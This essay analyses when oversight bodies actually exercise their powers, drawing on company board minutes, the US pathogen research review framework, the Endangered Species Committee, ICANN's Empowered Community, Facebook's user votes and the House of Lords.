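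An oversight body can use its veto to obtain information even when it doesn't fully understand what it is reviewing. Aghion and Tirole's footnote describes a principal who knows that one possible project would harm her but doesn't know which. Without investigating anything herself, she can refuse to approve any project until the agent gives her evidence that rules out the harmful one. But she must be able to verify the evidence, since an agent who wants approval could give a false assurance.

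Oversight bodies rarely treat a lack of information as grounds for refusal, sometimes because the default rule favors approval. American patent law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner needs a reason to refuse it, and not having had time to understand it isn't a valid one. As Frakes and Wasserman point out, examiners who are short of time may therefore grant patents that fail to meet the requirements.

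The members' own interests probably matter as well. A refusal annoys the proposer immediately, and the members may lose their seats or damage their working relationships. The harm from a bad approval is uncertain, may come years later and often falls on other people. Members who consider only the consequences for themselves may approve a proposal that the public would want them to stop.

Experience can also mislead an oversight body. If each approval carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, the body has about a 60 percent chance of getting through 50 approvals without one. Its members could easily mistake this modest luck for evidence that the proposers are reliable.

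A body can ask for more information instead of approving or refusing. This is easier than refusing and offends fewer people, so a body that takes its job seriously but wants to avoid conflict should do it fairly often.

### The minutes of eleven company boards

Outsiders rarely see whether boards ask such questions, because companies keep their minutes private. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. The minutes cover one year per company between 2007 and 2009, and include 155 board meetings, 247 committee meetings and 1,422 decisions.

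The boards voted against management in 0.9 percent of decisions and partly against it in another 1.5 percent, or about 2.5 percent in all. On business matters the total was only 1 percent. Management gave the boards more than one option in about 1 percent of decisions. At one company, the chief executive chose a new strategic partner himself and told the board afterwards. The directors' only decision, two meetings later, was whether to approve the legal papers.

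Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that directors asked for further information or an update on 8 percent of the issues they discussed, ranging from 1 percent at one company to 21 percent at another. In 63 percent of meetings, the board asked for information, took an initiative of its own or departed from management's proposal at least once. They therefore describe the boards as active monitors.

Two of the boards received similar requests to approve expensive early-retirement plans. At the first company, the chief executive gave a single figure for the cost and didn't explain what it included, and the board approved the plan almost immediately. At the second, the chief executive gave a detailed breakdown, but the directors also wanted to know who would qualify and which professions the company would recruit from. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after getting answers.

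In another pair of cases, both boards thought the annual budget was too high. One insisted on large cuts. The other approved the budget after the chief executive said he considered the board's intervention close to a vote of no confidence. Those directors had an objection and dropped it, so the consequences of using their power explain this approval better than a lack of information does.

The sample is small and unusual. Ministers chose the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 per meeting and had no personal stake in profits. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect boards with stronger financial incentives to be more active, but they note that in interviews, directors of large public companies also describe boards that avoid confrontation.

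### What a high approval rate can mean

These boards may have approved most proposals because the proposals were good, or because directors and managers had settled their differences before the vote. The minutes give some support to the second explanation. Directors often disagreed during the discussion and then voted with the majority. Each additional director present was associated with a roughly 20 percent higher likelihood that the board would depart from management's proposal. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach suggest that chief executives may find it harder to win over a large board in advance. But the minutes don't record conversations outside the meetings, so the amount of bargaining there is unknown.

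A board that understands few proposals can approve as many as a board that receives good ones. In the special case used in the table, the principal overrules a share E(1 − α) of the agent's proposals. A board that understands every proposal and disagrees with 2.5 percent of them will overrule 2.5 percent. A board that would disagree with half of them, but understands only one in twenty, will also overrule 2.5 percent. The first board blocks every proposal it disagrees with, while the second lets through 19 in 20 of the proposals it would have opposed if it had understood them.

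Requests for information help only slightly to distinguish informed approval from uninformed approval, because a board may ask nothing either when it already understands the proposal or when it doesn't know what to ask. The patent study gives stronger evidence because, like the tests for latent power, it shows the effect of a change. The same examiners approved more applications, and worse ones, when they had less time, so at least some of their approvals came from a lack of scrutiny. No comparable study shows what the Israeli directors would have done with more time or better information.

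Votes on proposals can also understate a board's power over the people who make the proposals. Four of the eleven companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive during the year, and in at least two cases the board forced out someone who seemed to have left by choice. One of these executives had stopped reporting the company's worsening results to the board. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that he was not the right person, and some of them told him so. He found another job, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

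## Review boards that depend on others to send them cases

A board that relies on others to send it cases may never see most of the cases it was set up to review, even if it understands every one it receives. The company directors in the last section didn't have this problem, because they received the proposals they were supposed to judge.

### Who starts a review

Review boards differ in their trigger, the event or request that must come before they may act. Some pick their own cases, as the airports' Board of Review could when it wanted to delay a plan. Others must be sent every case of a certain kind, as research ethics committees usually are. Under referral, someone else decides which cases the board sees. That may be an outsider with a complaint, such as a losing bidder for a government contract, or an official who sorts proposals beforehand.

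When referral is optional, an official who doesn't send a case to the review board may simply have used the discretion that the rules allow. Withholding a case from a compulsory review breaks a rule, though people can still do it, as President Bush did when he authorised surveillance without going to the surveillance court.

### How cases get lost

Before a case reaches the board, someone usually has to notice a risk, judge that it falls within the board's scope and refer it. Suppose people notice 80 percent of the risks the board was set up to review, judge half of those to be in scope and refer half of the remainder. The board then sees only 20 percent of the cases it was meant to review (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5), although no step loses more than half.

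Better training in spotting risks would have a limited effect. The board's share would rise only to 25 percent if people noticed every risk, but to 40 percent if they referred every case they judged in scope.

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, so that a case that passes one step is no more likely than any other to pass the next. In practice an obvious danger probably passes every step easily, while a subtle one may fail at any of them. Suppose half the dangerous projects are obvious and half are subtle:

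| Dangerous projects | Noticed | Judged in scope | Referred | Reach the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Subtle | 60% | 10% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Average | 80% | 50% | 50% | 41% |

The average rate at each step is the same as before, but the board now sees about twice as many cases. It sees almost none of the subtle ones, which are probably where expert reviewers would help most.

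### The pathogen review group

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger properties, often to learn how a pandemic might start or to prepare vaccines. In 2012 scientists published two experiments that made a dangerous bird flu virus transmissible between mammals. Two years later the US government paused funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, identified 21 affected projects.

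In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, replaced the pause with a review framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are microbes that scientists have made more transmissible or virulent, and that are likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. A group of HHS officials from several disciplines would weigh each project's risks and benefits before the department funded it.

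The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress. According to its report *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the review group could review only the proposals that a funding agency referred to it. An agency referred a proposal if it decided that it could "reasonably" anticipate that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. The group then made a recommendation, which the agency was free to reject. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of the National Institutes of Health most involved in this research, a programme officer picked out proposals that might qualify, and an internal committee decided which of them to refer.

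By September 2022 the group had reviewed three proposals, all about influenza and all from NIAID. Two were bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted. The group supported letting them continue, and NIAID added the reporting duties the group recommended. The group found the third proposal acceptable with extra safeguards. NIH told GAO that it funded this project only after a revision replaced the planned methods with ones that did not involve enhanced pathogens.

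The group may have had real power in the third case, because the plan changed, although GAO did not establish that the review caused the change. The group's advice also seems to have mattered in the other two cases. The weakness was in the earlier choice of which cases to send to the group.

The framework's definition was narrower than the pause's, since it required a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Some researchers may also have avoided such experiments because they expected a review. The difference between the 21 projects caught by the pause and the three reviews therefore does not show that agencies held back 18 cases. Working out what share of relevant cases reached the group would require checking the proposals that agencies did not refer, which the group had no power to do.

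GAO's main criticism was that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. HHS officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, but NIAID had instructed its staff, in guidance it wrote itself, to include doubtful cases. GAO reasonably took this as a sign that the official wording was not enough.

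The definition also left out natural viruses, however dangerous, along with surveillance and some vaccine work. NIH funded EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, to work on bat coronaviruses related to SARS, but did not refer the grant for review. Officials told GAO that nobody had shown these viruses to infect people, and that they didn't expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to humans. They had to predict the results of the experiments to decide that the case was out of scope, and making such predictions is a large part of what specialist reviewers are there to do.

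The government's biosecurity advisers raised a similar concern, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. In a draft report, they warned that the emphasis on "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent pathogens could lead officials to overlook some research.

Outsiders were unlikely to find such gaps. HHS did not publish the qualifications of the group's members or explain how they applied the criteria, partly because staff had received threats. GAO recommended that HHS define the referral standard and publish whatever was not sensitive. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. A later GAO study found that HHS still did not routinely tell the public about important risks and safeguards, according to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*.

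### After the 2025 executive order

The Biden administration issued a broader policy in 2024, which was due to start in May 2025. That month President Trump instead ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write new rules. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaces the 2024 policy and the 2017 guidance behind the HHS framework.

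The new policy bans federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of certain results, such as a microbe that spreads more easily or resists treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. A project that only might produce such a result can still receive funding, but a single new review board must examine it first.

Cases still reach this board through other people. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project could qualify. If it could, a committee at the researcher's institution helps analyse the risks and benefits. The funding agency checks the researchers' statements, looks for projects they should have flagged and notifies the board. The board should make its recommendation within 90 days if practicable, and the agency then decides.

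The main improvement is that the board can look for cases nobody flagged. It may randomly audit up to 25 percent of the statements in which researchers say their work does not qualify. In the example where 20 percent of cases reach the board, auditing a quarter of the rest would raise the share to 40 percent, provided the auditors recognised every danger. But the policy does not require a minimum number of audits.

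In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson notes that responsibility now rests squarely on lead researchers, who know the work best. But they may gain by keeping quiet, like the agent in Aghion and Tirole's model, because a review could delay or end the project. A researcher who makes a false statement can lose federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years, a penalty meant to counter this incentive.

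Such a heavy penalty may push cautious researchers to flag harmless work or abandon it. The American Society for Microbiology argues that the banned categories are so broad that they will weaken the country's response to infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A clearer test would reduce both kinds of error. Under the policy, a project has the "potential" for a dangerous result if experts would expect that result with a "non-trivial likelihood". This is more precise than the 2017 wording, but experts can still disagree about what is trivial. A RAND working paper, *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), urges agencies to adopt objective criteria.

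The suspension has also reversed the default. Under the 2017 framework, a project could go ahead if nobody referred it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all flagged projects paused until the new system is in place. Agencies have until 18 October 2026 to set up the board and until 17 November to issue guidance.

### The Endangered Species Committee

A low number of cases means something different for the US Endangered Species Committee. The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to fund, approve or carry out projects that are likely to threaten a listed species' survival. In 1978 Congress created the committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", to make exceptions. Its members are six senior federal officials and one person from each affected state.

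Two triggers can bring the committee a case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains. The ordinary one is an application from a federal agency, a state governor or a company that needs a federal permit. Before applying, the agency must consult the government's wildlife experts, who look for a safer version of the project. A cabinet secretary then screens the application. To grant it, the committee must find that:

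- no reasonable alternative exists;
- the project's benefits outweigh those of other courses of action;
- the project matters to a region or the nation;
- the applicant followed the rules in good faith.

The other trigger is a finding by the Secretary of Defense that national security requires an exemption. In that case, the law says the committee "shall grant" one.

The committee has decided four cases:

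| Year | Project | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Refused |
| 1979 | Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Exempted, with conditions |
| 1992 | Federal timber sales, Oregon | Exempted in part |
| 2026 | Oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico | Exempted |

Earthjustice, an environmental law group, counts three meetings in *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections*, while NationofChange counts four in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ grants fossil fuel exemption affecting endangered species protections* (2026). The counts probably differ because the committee decided both dam cases on the same day in 1979.

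Congress meant the committee for extreme conflicts between a project and a species' survival, and expected consultation to settle the rest. An agency that can move a road or change its building season has no need to apply. Four cases in 48 years are therefore compatible with a system that works as Congress planned, and aren't by themselves evidence of failure.

The 2026 meeting was the first in almost 34 years. On 31 March the committee voted unanimously to exempt oil and gas activities in the Gulf, including those under new leases issued through 2029. The meeting lasted about 15 minutes, according to The Lens' *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico* (2026). In 2025, the federal fisheries service had found that without precautions the oil and gas activities could threaten the survival of Rice's whale. It estimated that 51 of the whales remained.

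Under the ordinary tests, the committee would have struggled to find that no reasonable alternative to an exemption existed, because the fisheries service had already set out measures to protect the whales and companies had been following them. But this case came through the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, who argued that lawsuits over endangered species threatened to halt production and so harm military readiness. The news site Deceleration reported that the committee's chair, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, said it had to grant the exemption after such a finding.

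If Burgum was right, the committee had no choice in how it voted, and the real power lay with the official who could trigger the exemption. The vote shows that the exemption power had survived three decades without use, but it gives little evidence about the committee's own influence. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether the committee should also have followed the ordinary process, and several groups have sued over the committee's findings.

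### When referral works

The best argument for referral is that it protects a board from overload, which can turn review into routine approval. Suppose a board faces 1,000 proposals a year, ten of them dangerous, and has time to study 50 properly. It recognises 90 percent of the dangerous proposals it studies, but would recognise only 30 percent if it skimmed all 1,000.

Skimming would catch three of the ten dangerous proposals. If officials select 50 proposals that include all ten, the board will catch nine. If their 50 include only two of the ten, as in the 20 percent example, it will catch about two, fewer than by skimming. With these numbers, referral catches more than skimming only if officials pass on more than a third of the dangerous proposals.

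Compulsory oversight can also burden people outside the board. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories that hold listed dangerous microbes must register and accept inspections. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials kept the virus off the list because laboratories would have had to report every positive patient sample. Even this compulsory system depended partly on voluntary disclosure. Officials added certain hybrids of the Covid-19 and SARS viruses in 2021, after an official at a research institution volunteered that it was planning such work.

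Referral is most reliable when the people who make it can recognise the right cases and have a reason to send them. A company that wants an exemption from species protection has good reason to apply to the Endangered Species Committee, as a losing bidder does to protest. But a funding agency that likes a proposal, or a scientist who has spent years preparing it, may prefer that no board sees it. If the committee receives no applications, the most likely explanation is that few people need an exemption badly enough to apply. A pathogen board, however, may receive no referrals either because there are no dangerous projects or because the people who run them have judged them safe.

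Audits can help tell these apart, but a small random sample may miss rare dangers. If officials hold back eight dangerous proposals among 950, a random check of 40 has less than a one in three chance of including even one. Checking a quarter of the 950 would be much more likely to include one, but it would give about 240 extra cases to a board with time for 50. It may be more efficient to start with proposals that someone flagged as risky and someone else then ruled out of scope. NIAID's two-stage process would have produced such a list, though it would have left out any risks its programme officers never noticed.

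## Multi-stakeholder councils and the threshold for acting

A multi-stakeholder council may have a clear power, good information and a case in front of it, and still fail to act because its members don't agree. This is more likely when the threshold, the number of groups that must agree, is high.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose a council can act only if at least four of its five groups agree, and each group agrees with probability 0.7, independently of the others. All five agree 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵), and exactly four agree 36 percent of the time (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3), so the council acts 53 percent of the time. If each group agrees with probability 0.5, the council acts only 19 percent of the time.

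An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the rule counts only supporters. Two groups that miss the deadline can stop the other three from acting.

Real groups' views are rarely independent, since they read the same news and often lobby each other. At the extreme, all five always take the same view:

| Groups' views | Chance that each agrees | Council acts if three must agree | Council acts if four must agree |
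|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 84% | 53% |
| Identical | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Independent | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| Identical | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A high threshold is easier to reach when members share views, and can be impossible to reach when their views are opposed. For example, a council might need four votes from five groups, three speaking for users and two for companies. If the user groups want to act exactly when the company groups don't, the council will never reach four votes, even if each group favours action half the time.

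These odds also affect whether any group starts a challenge. Suppose blocking a bad budget is worth 10 to each of the five groups, but the group that organises the challenge has to spend 4 and needs three of the other four to join. If each joins with probability 0.7, the challenge succeeds 65 percent of the time, so the organiser can expect to gain 6.5 and should go ahead. If the probability is 0.5, the challenge succeeds 31 percent of the time, and the organiser's expected gain of 3.1 is less than the 4 it would spend. The five groups together could have expected to gain about 16, but the organiser does all the spending and gets only a fifth of the benefit. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) made this problem famous.

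### ICANN's Empowered Community

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses. When US government oversight of it ended in 2016, a new association called the Empowered Community gained legal powers over its board. The association has five members, each of which is itself a committee or council:

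- the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), for individual internet users;
- the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), for governments;
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), for domains such as .com;
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO), for domains such as .uk;
- the Address Supporting Organization (ASO), for the regional registries that hand out internet addresses.

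Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), the Empowered Community can reject budgets, plans and ordinary bylaws changes, remove directors, and go to court to enforce its decisions. To reject something the board has adopted, it must follow four steps:

1. Within 21 days of the board's notice, at least one of the five groups accepts a petition from an individual. A petition against a budget must rest on a significant issue that someone raised during the public consultation.
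2. Within another seven days, at least one other group supports the petition.
3. Within a further 21 days, ICANN holds a public forum, where directors and staff are expected to answer concerns.
4. Each group then has 21 days to support the petition, object or abstain. A group that doesn't reply counts as abstaining.

Removing directors follows a similar path, with these thresholds:

| Power | Groups needed to reach the forum | Groups needed to decide |
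|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget or plan | 2 | 4 |
| Reject an ordinary bylaws change | 2 | 3 |
| Remove a director chosen by the nominating committee | 2 | 3 |
| Remove the whole board except the president | 3 | 4 |

A decision fails if more than one group objects. This rule adds nothing where four groups must agree, because only one is left to object. Where three must agree, the other two can block the decision if both object, but not if either abstains. Seven of the 16 directors are each nominated by a single group, which can remove its nominee with a three-quarters majority and without anyone else's consent.

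Each group also has an internal threshold. The GNSO Council (2026), for instance, needs a simple majority in each of its two houses to join a petition. If each house independently agrees with probability 0.7, the GNSO joins only 49 percent of the time.

Some groups may also abstain on principle. Domain Incite's *GNSO mulls lawyering up over auction fund dispute* reports that, during a debate about contract terms that restrict content on generic domains, the ASO and ccNSO gave no opinion on a possible bylaws change because they thought such matters were outside their remit. If both always stayed out of disputes over generic domains, a power that needs four groups could never be used in those disputes. A power that needs three would require all three remaining groups to agree, which happens 34 percent of the time if each agrees with probability 0.7.

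### The record since 2016

For almost nine years, no group tried to use these powers against the board. Support staff recorded in notices such as Sahin (2022) and Sahin (2025) that the periods for challenging the annual budget had ended, and the budgets stood.

The first attempt came in June 2025, when ALAC petitioned the Empowered Community to request a reconsideration of the board's decision to put off the next community-led review of ICANN's accountability indefinitely. The bylaws require such a review every five years, but the board preferred to review the whole system of reviews first. The request needed the support of three groups, with no more than one objecting. Murphy (2025), in *ICANN’s mighty overlord flexes on transparency*, thought governments were ALAC's most natural ally. He also noted that many participants are volunteers or have day jobs, and that reviews already take up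 much of their time.

No other group supported the petition, and the ccNSO objected, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*. The ccNSO argued that constant reviewing had become a vicious cycle and that the community should pause to reconsider it. The GNSO put off its vote until August, after the July deadline. Emails in DiBiase's *Petition for an EC Request Reconsideration on on the postponement of ATRT4* (2025) show that a GNSO constituency representing intellectual property interests had wanted to back ALAC, but a constituency can't join a petition by itself.

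In May 2026 the board approved a bylaws change that would suspend the reviews for up to two years, and ALAC petitioned again. In its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), ALAC calculated that the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, nine years after the last. It also complained that the other groups had dismissed the 2025 petition without explanation, although the ccNSO had given its reasons.

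This time ALAC needed one more group to join within seven days, and none did. Wheeler (2026), in *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*, recorded the failure and noted that nobody had petitioned against that year's budgets and plans. The ccNSO (2026) held a special meeting and decided not to support the petition. Chew (2026), in *GNSO Council has not supported the ALAC Rejection Action Petition*, reported that several groups within the GNSO agreed with some of ALAC's points but not strongly enough to vote for joining. The ASO asked the regional registries' communities for their views, received none in favour, and took that as a reason not to support the petition (NRO, *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community*, 2026).

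Both petitions failed long before the final vote, so the high thresholds did not directly block them. If each of the other four groups had had a 50 percent chance of joining, there would have been a 94 percent chance that at least one joined. The better explanation is that most of the groups disagreed with ALAC or didn't care enough to act. The final threshold may still have mattered indirectly, because a group has little reason to join a petition it expects to fail later. Two petitions about the same dispute are a very small sample, and the groups might respond differently to a budget that harmed them all.

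The default rule is less favourable to the board when it wants to change a fundamental bylaw, because the change fails unless three groups approve it. A transcript from ICANN (2026) records an Empowered Community public forum on one such approval in June 2026, days after ALAC's second petition lapsed.

### Capture and discipline

The main argument for high thresholds is that they prevent capture, in which one faction uses a common power for its own ends. ICANN's bylaws list "avoiding capture" among its core values. If any one group could reject the budget, it could hold up ICANN's work until it got a concession. Suppose each of the five groups has an independent 20 percent chance of wanting to reject a good budget. The budget would be rejected 67 percent of the time if one group were enough, but less than 1 percent of the time if four had to agree.

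This is a good reason not to let a single group act alone, but it doesn't settle whether the threshold should be three or four. A high threshold also makes the council easier to disable. A company would have to win over four groups to use the power to reject budgets, but would need only two to stay out to block its use. And if one company funds several groups, their votes are no longer independent, so requiring four of them gives less protection than four independent votes would.

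ICANN's bylaws lower the threshold for acting when the Empowered Community challenges a board decision that carries out formal advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). The GAC has a conflict of interest and can't vote, so a decision that would normally need four groups needs three. Without the lower threshold, all four remaining groups would have to agree.

Defenders of the Empowered Community can also argue that it has latent power, because directors may adjust their plans to avoid a challenge. One episode gives this some support. When the owner of the registry for .org domains planned to sell it, the ASO asked ICANN for documents to help it decide whether to use its Empowered Community powers, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*. ICANN's board blocked the sale in April 2020, but California's attorney general had urged it to do so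 two weeks earlier, which gave the board another strong reason to refuse.

The dispute over reviews suggests the opposite. ALAC had objected to the suspension during the public consultation, but few of its recommendations appeared in the final text. The board may have judged correctly that no other group would join a challenge. Under a four-of-five rule, a board that wants to protect its budget has to satisfy only the two groups easiest to please and can ignore the other three. The Empowered Community may therefore restrain the board from doing something nearly everyone opposes, but it offers little protection to a group with a complaint the others don't share.

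### A survey of 40 initiatives

In 2020 MSI Integrity, a non-profit that studies multi-stakeholder initiatives, published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a study of 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies, often on labour or the environment. The study drew on about ten years of the organisation's research, including a database of how the initiatives were set up and run. It concluded that they had not been effective at holding companies to account for abuses, protecting the people affected or getting them remedies such as compensation.

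The study did not compare initiatives with high and low voting thresholds, so it can't show that thresholds caused the failures. But it found that workers and communities affected by the companies seldom had seats on the governing bodies, which suggests another reason for inaction. The people who would most want to use a power may have no vote on it, and in that case a lower threshold would not help them.

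### Facebook's user votes

Facebook gave a joint power to individuals instead of groups. After a backlash over its terms of service in early 2009, it let users vote on its governing documents. The result was binding only if at least 30 percent of active users took part, and otherwise it was advisory. Facebook held three votes:

| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
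| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 0.3% | 60 million | About 75% for the new terms |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 270 million | 87% for the old terms |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07% | 300 million | 88% for the old terms |

Facebook adopted its new terms each time. In 2009 it chose to treat the result as valid despite the low turnout, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). It also said it would consider lowering the threshold, ABC News reported in *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, but the threshold was still 30 percent in 2012. When users voted against the company that June, Facebook applied it and treated their votes as advice, according to a company statement in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*.

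The December vote was on Facebook's proposal to end the voting system and allow itself to share data with affiliates such as Instagram, as Silicon Republic's *Facebook site governance vote closes, announcement on changes to follow* described. The proposal drew more than 20,000 comments, enough to trigger a vote under the existing rules, according to The Daily Dot. Users rejected it by 589,141 votes to 79,731. The result would have been binding only if about 450 times as many people had voted. Facebook adopted the changes the next day.

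Fewer than one user in a thousand had voted, and Facebook could fairly argue that such a small minority shouldn't bind a billion people. Schrage (2012) stressed in *Our Site Governance Vote* that the company had publicised the vote by email and in users' news feeds. But low turnout doesn't show that the other users agreed with Facebook. Reading two long legal documents takes time, and a user who expected turnout to fall far short of the threshold had almost no reason to bother. Researchers had already called the system "democracy theatre" in 2009, according to IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*.

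Users may have had more influence through their comments. Schrage, a Facebook vice president, wrote that users' comments and talks with regulators had led the company to clarify its proposals on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliates. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't separate the users' influence from the regulators'. Facebook, now Meta, later set up an Oversight Board to review its content decisions but did not bring back the user votes.

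Facebook's users needed a 30 percent turnout to keep their power. By contrast, ICANN's board can't dissolve the Empowered Community unless at least three of the Community's five groups approve, so it would survive even if none responded.

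## Upper chambers and the loss of powers through disuse

The Empowered Community keeps its legal powers however rarely it uses them, but a body can lose a power in practice if long disuse makes other people treat any new use as an abuse. Britain's unelected House of Lords has lost power both in law and in practice. Legislation ended its veto over most bills, and it now rarely uses some of the powers it still has.

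### How the Lords lost its veto

Until 1911 Britain's House of Lords could reject any bill, but by custom it left taxation to the elected House of Commons. In 1860 it tested that custom by rejecting a bill to abolish the tax on paper. The following year the chancellor, William Gladstone, put all his tax measures into one bill, so that the Lords could stop the paper measure only by rejecting the whole budget. The Lords passed the bill because it saw losing the budget as worse than losing the paper tax.

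In November 1909 the Lords rejected a whole budget for the first time in more than 200 years. David Lloyd George, the Liberal chancellor, wanted higher taxes on land and large incomes to pay for pensions and warships. Conservative peers said the voters should decide first, and the Lords voted the budget down by 350 to 75. The Commons declared this a breach of the constitution. At the election of January 1910 the Liberals lost their majority but stayed in office with Irish and Labour support, and the Lords then passed the budget.

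The government next set out to limit the Lords' powers and fought a second election in December. King George V had privately agreed to create enough new Liberal peers to outvote the Conservatives if necessary. Faced with that threat, the Lords approved the Parliament Act 1911 by 131 votes to 114.

Under the Parliament Act 1911, a bill that deals only with taxes or public spending becomes law after a month even if the House of Lords has not passed it. The Lords could delay most other bills for about two years, after which the Commons could enact them alone. The Parliament Act 1949 cut the delay to about one year. The Lords kept a full veto over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years, and over bills that start in the Lords.

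Seven Acts have become law without the Lords' consent under this procedure:

| Act | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Government of Ireland Act 1914 | Irish self-government |
| Welsh Church Act 1914 | Ended the Church of England's official status in Wales |
| Parliament Act 1949 | Shortened the Lords' delay |
| War Crimes Act 1991 | Allowed trials for Nazi-era killings abroad |
| European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 | Voting by party list |
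| Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 | Equal age of consent for gay men |
| Hunting Act 2004 | Banned hunting with dogs in England and Wales |

Supporters of hunting went to court over the Hunting Act 2004, which had been passed under the Parliament Acts without the Lords' consent. They argued that the Parliament Act 1949 was invalid because the Commons had used the 1911 Act's procedure to loosen that procedure's own limits. The law lords, then the country's highest court, rejected the argument in 2005.

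The Lords' power to delay a bill by one year matters most near the end of a parliament, because a government that introduces a disputed bill in its last year can't override the Lords unless it wins the next election.

### Restraint that no law requires

In 1945 Labour won a large majority in the Commons but had few peers in the Lords. The Conservative leader in the Lords, later the Marquess of Salisbury, accepted that peers should not block measures the winning party had put to the voters. Under the resulting Salisbury convention, the Lords does not vote down a bill that carries out a manifesto promise, or destroy it by amendment, but it may still revise the details.

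Some Liberal Democrat peers questioned the convention after Labour won the 2005 election with 35 percent of the vote. They also argued that a bargain between a Labour government and a chamber of hereditary Conservatives had lost its purpose in 1999, when Parliament removed most hereditary peers. Their objection has some merit, since few voters read manifestos and many vote for a party despite some of its promises. But the convention gives both sides a fairly clear rule, and nothing has replaced it.

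The Lords can also reject secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act, but it has done so only a few times since the Second World War. The Parliament Acts do not cover these rules, so where the Lords' approval is required, its refusal is final. In 1994 the House passed a motion asserting its freedom to vote on any such rules.

In October 2015 the government asked Parliament to approve cuts of about £4.4 billion a year to tax credits, which top up low wages. Peers voted 310 to 99 against rejecting the cuts outright, but then voted to withhold approval until the government had responded to an independent analysis of the cuts and offered at least three years' protection to people who would lose money. A month later the chancellor, George Osborne, abandoned the cuts.

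Ministers said that the Lords had broken its convention of leaving financial matters to the Commons. Peers replied that the government could have put the cuts in a finance bill, which they couldn't have stopped, and had chosen a weaker procedure. The prime minister, David Cameron, asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative leader of the House, to review the Lords' powers. Strathclyde set out three options:

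- take secondary legislation away from the Lords altogether;
- write down the limits on its veto in a resolution of the House;
- let the Lords ask the Commons to think again, but give the Commons the final say.

He recommended the third. In November 2016 the government said it would not legislate for the time being, so the Lords' win stood and the House kept its veto.

The episode may still have made peers more cautious. In June 2023 a Green peer moved to reject new rules that widened police powers over protests. Labour opposed the rules but abstained, saying that an unelected house should not overrule the elected one, and the motion failed by 154 votes to 68. Labour also hoped to be in government soon, so it had its own reasons to preserve the custom.

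### What a defeat achieves

The Lords defeats the government far more often than it blocks a bill. Most defeats are on amendments, which the Commons can reverse. In *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* (2008), Meg Russell and Maria Sciara tracked government defeats after the 1999 reform and found that the government accepted most or all of what the Lords had asked for in about four in ten cases, often on important subjects.

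That is a lot of influence for a chamber that gives way in nearly every final confrontation. The figure may understate the Lords' effect because it leaves out changes that ministers made early to avoid a defeat. But ministers may have been ready to make some of the accepted changes anyway.

Two bills in 2025 fit the pattern. Peers repeatedly backed amendments to a data bill that would have made AI companies disclose their use of copyrighted works. Ministers promised reports on the subject but not a duty to disclose, and the Lords let the bill pass in June. Peers did better on the Employment Rights Bill. Labour's manifesto had promised protection from unfair dismissal from the first day in a job, but the Salisbury convention did not stop the Lords from insisting on a six-month qualifying period. In November, after talks between unions and employers, the government accepted six months.

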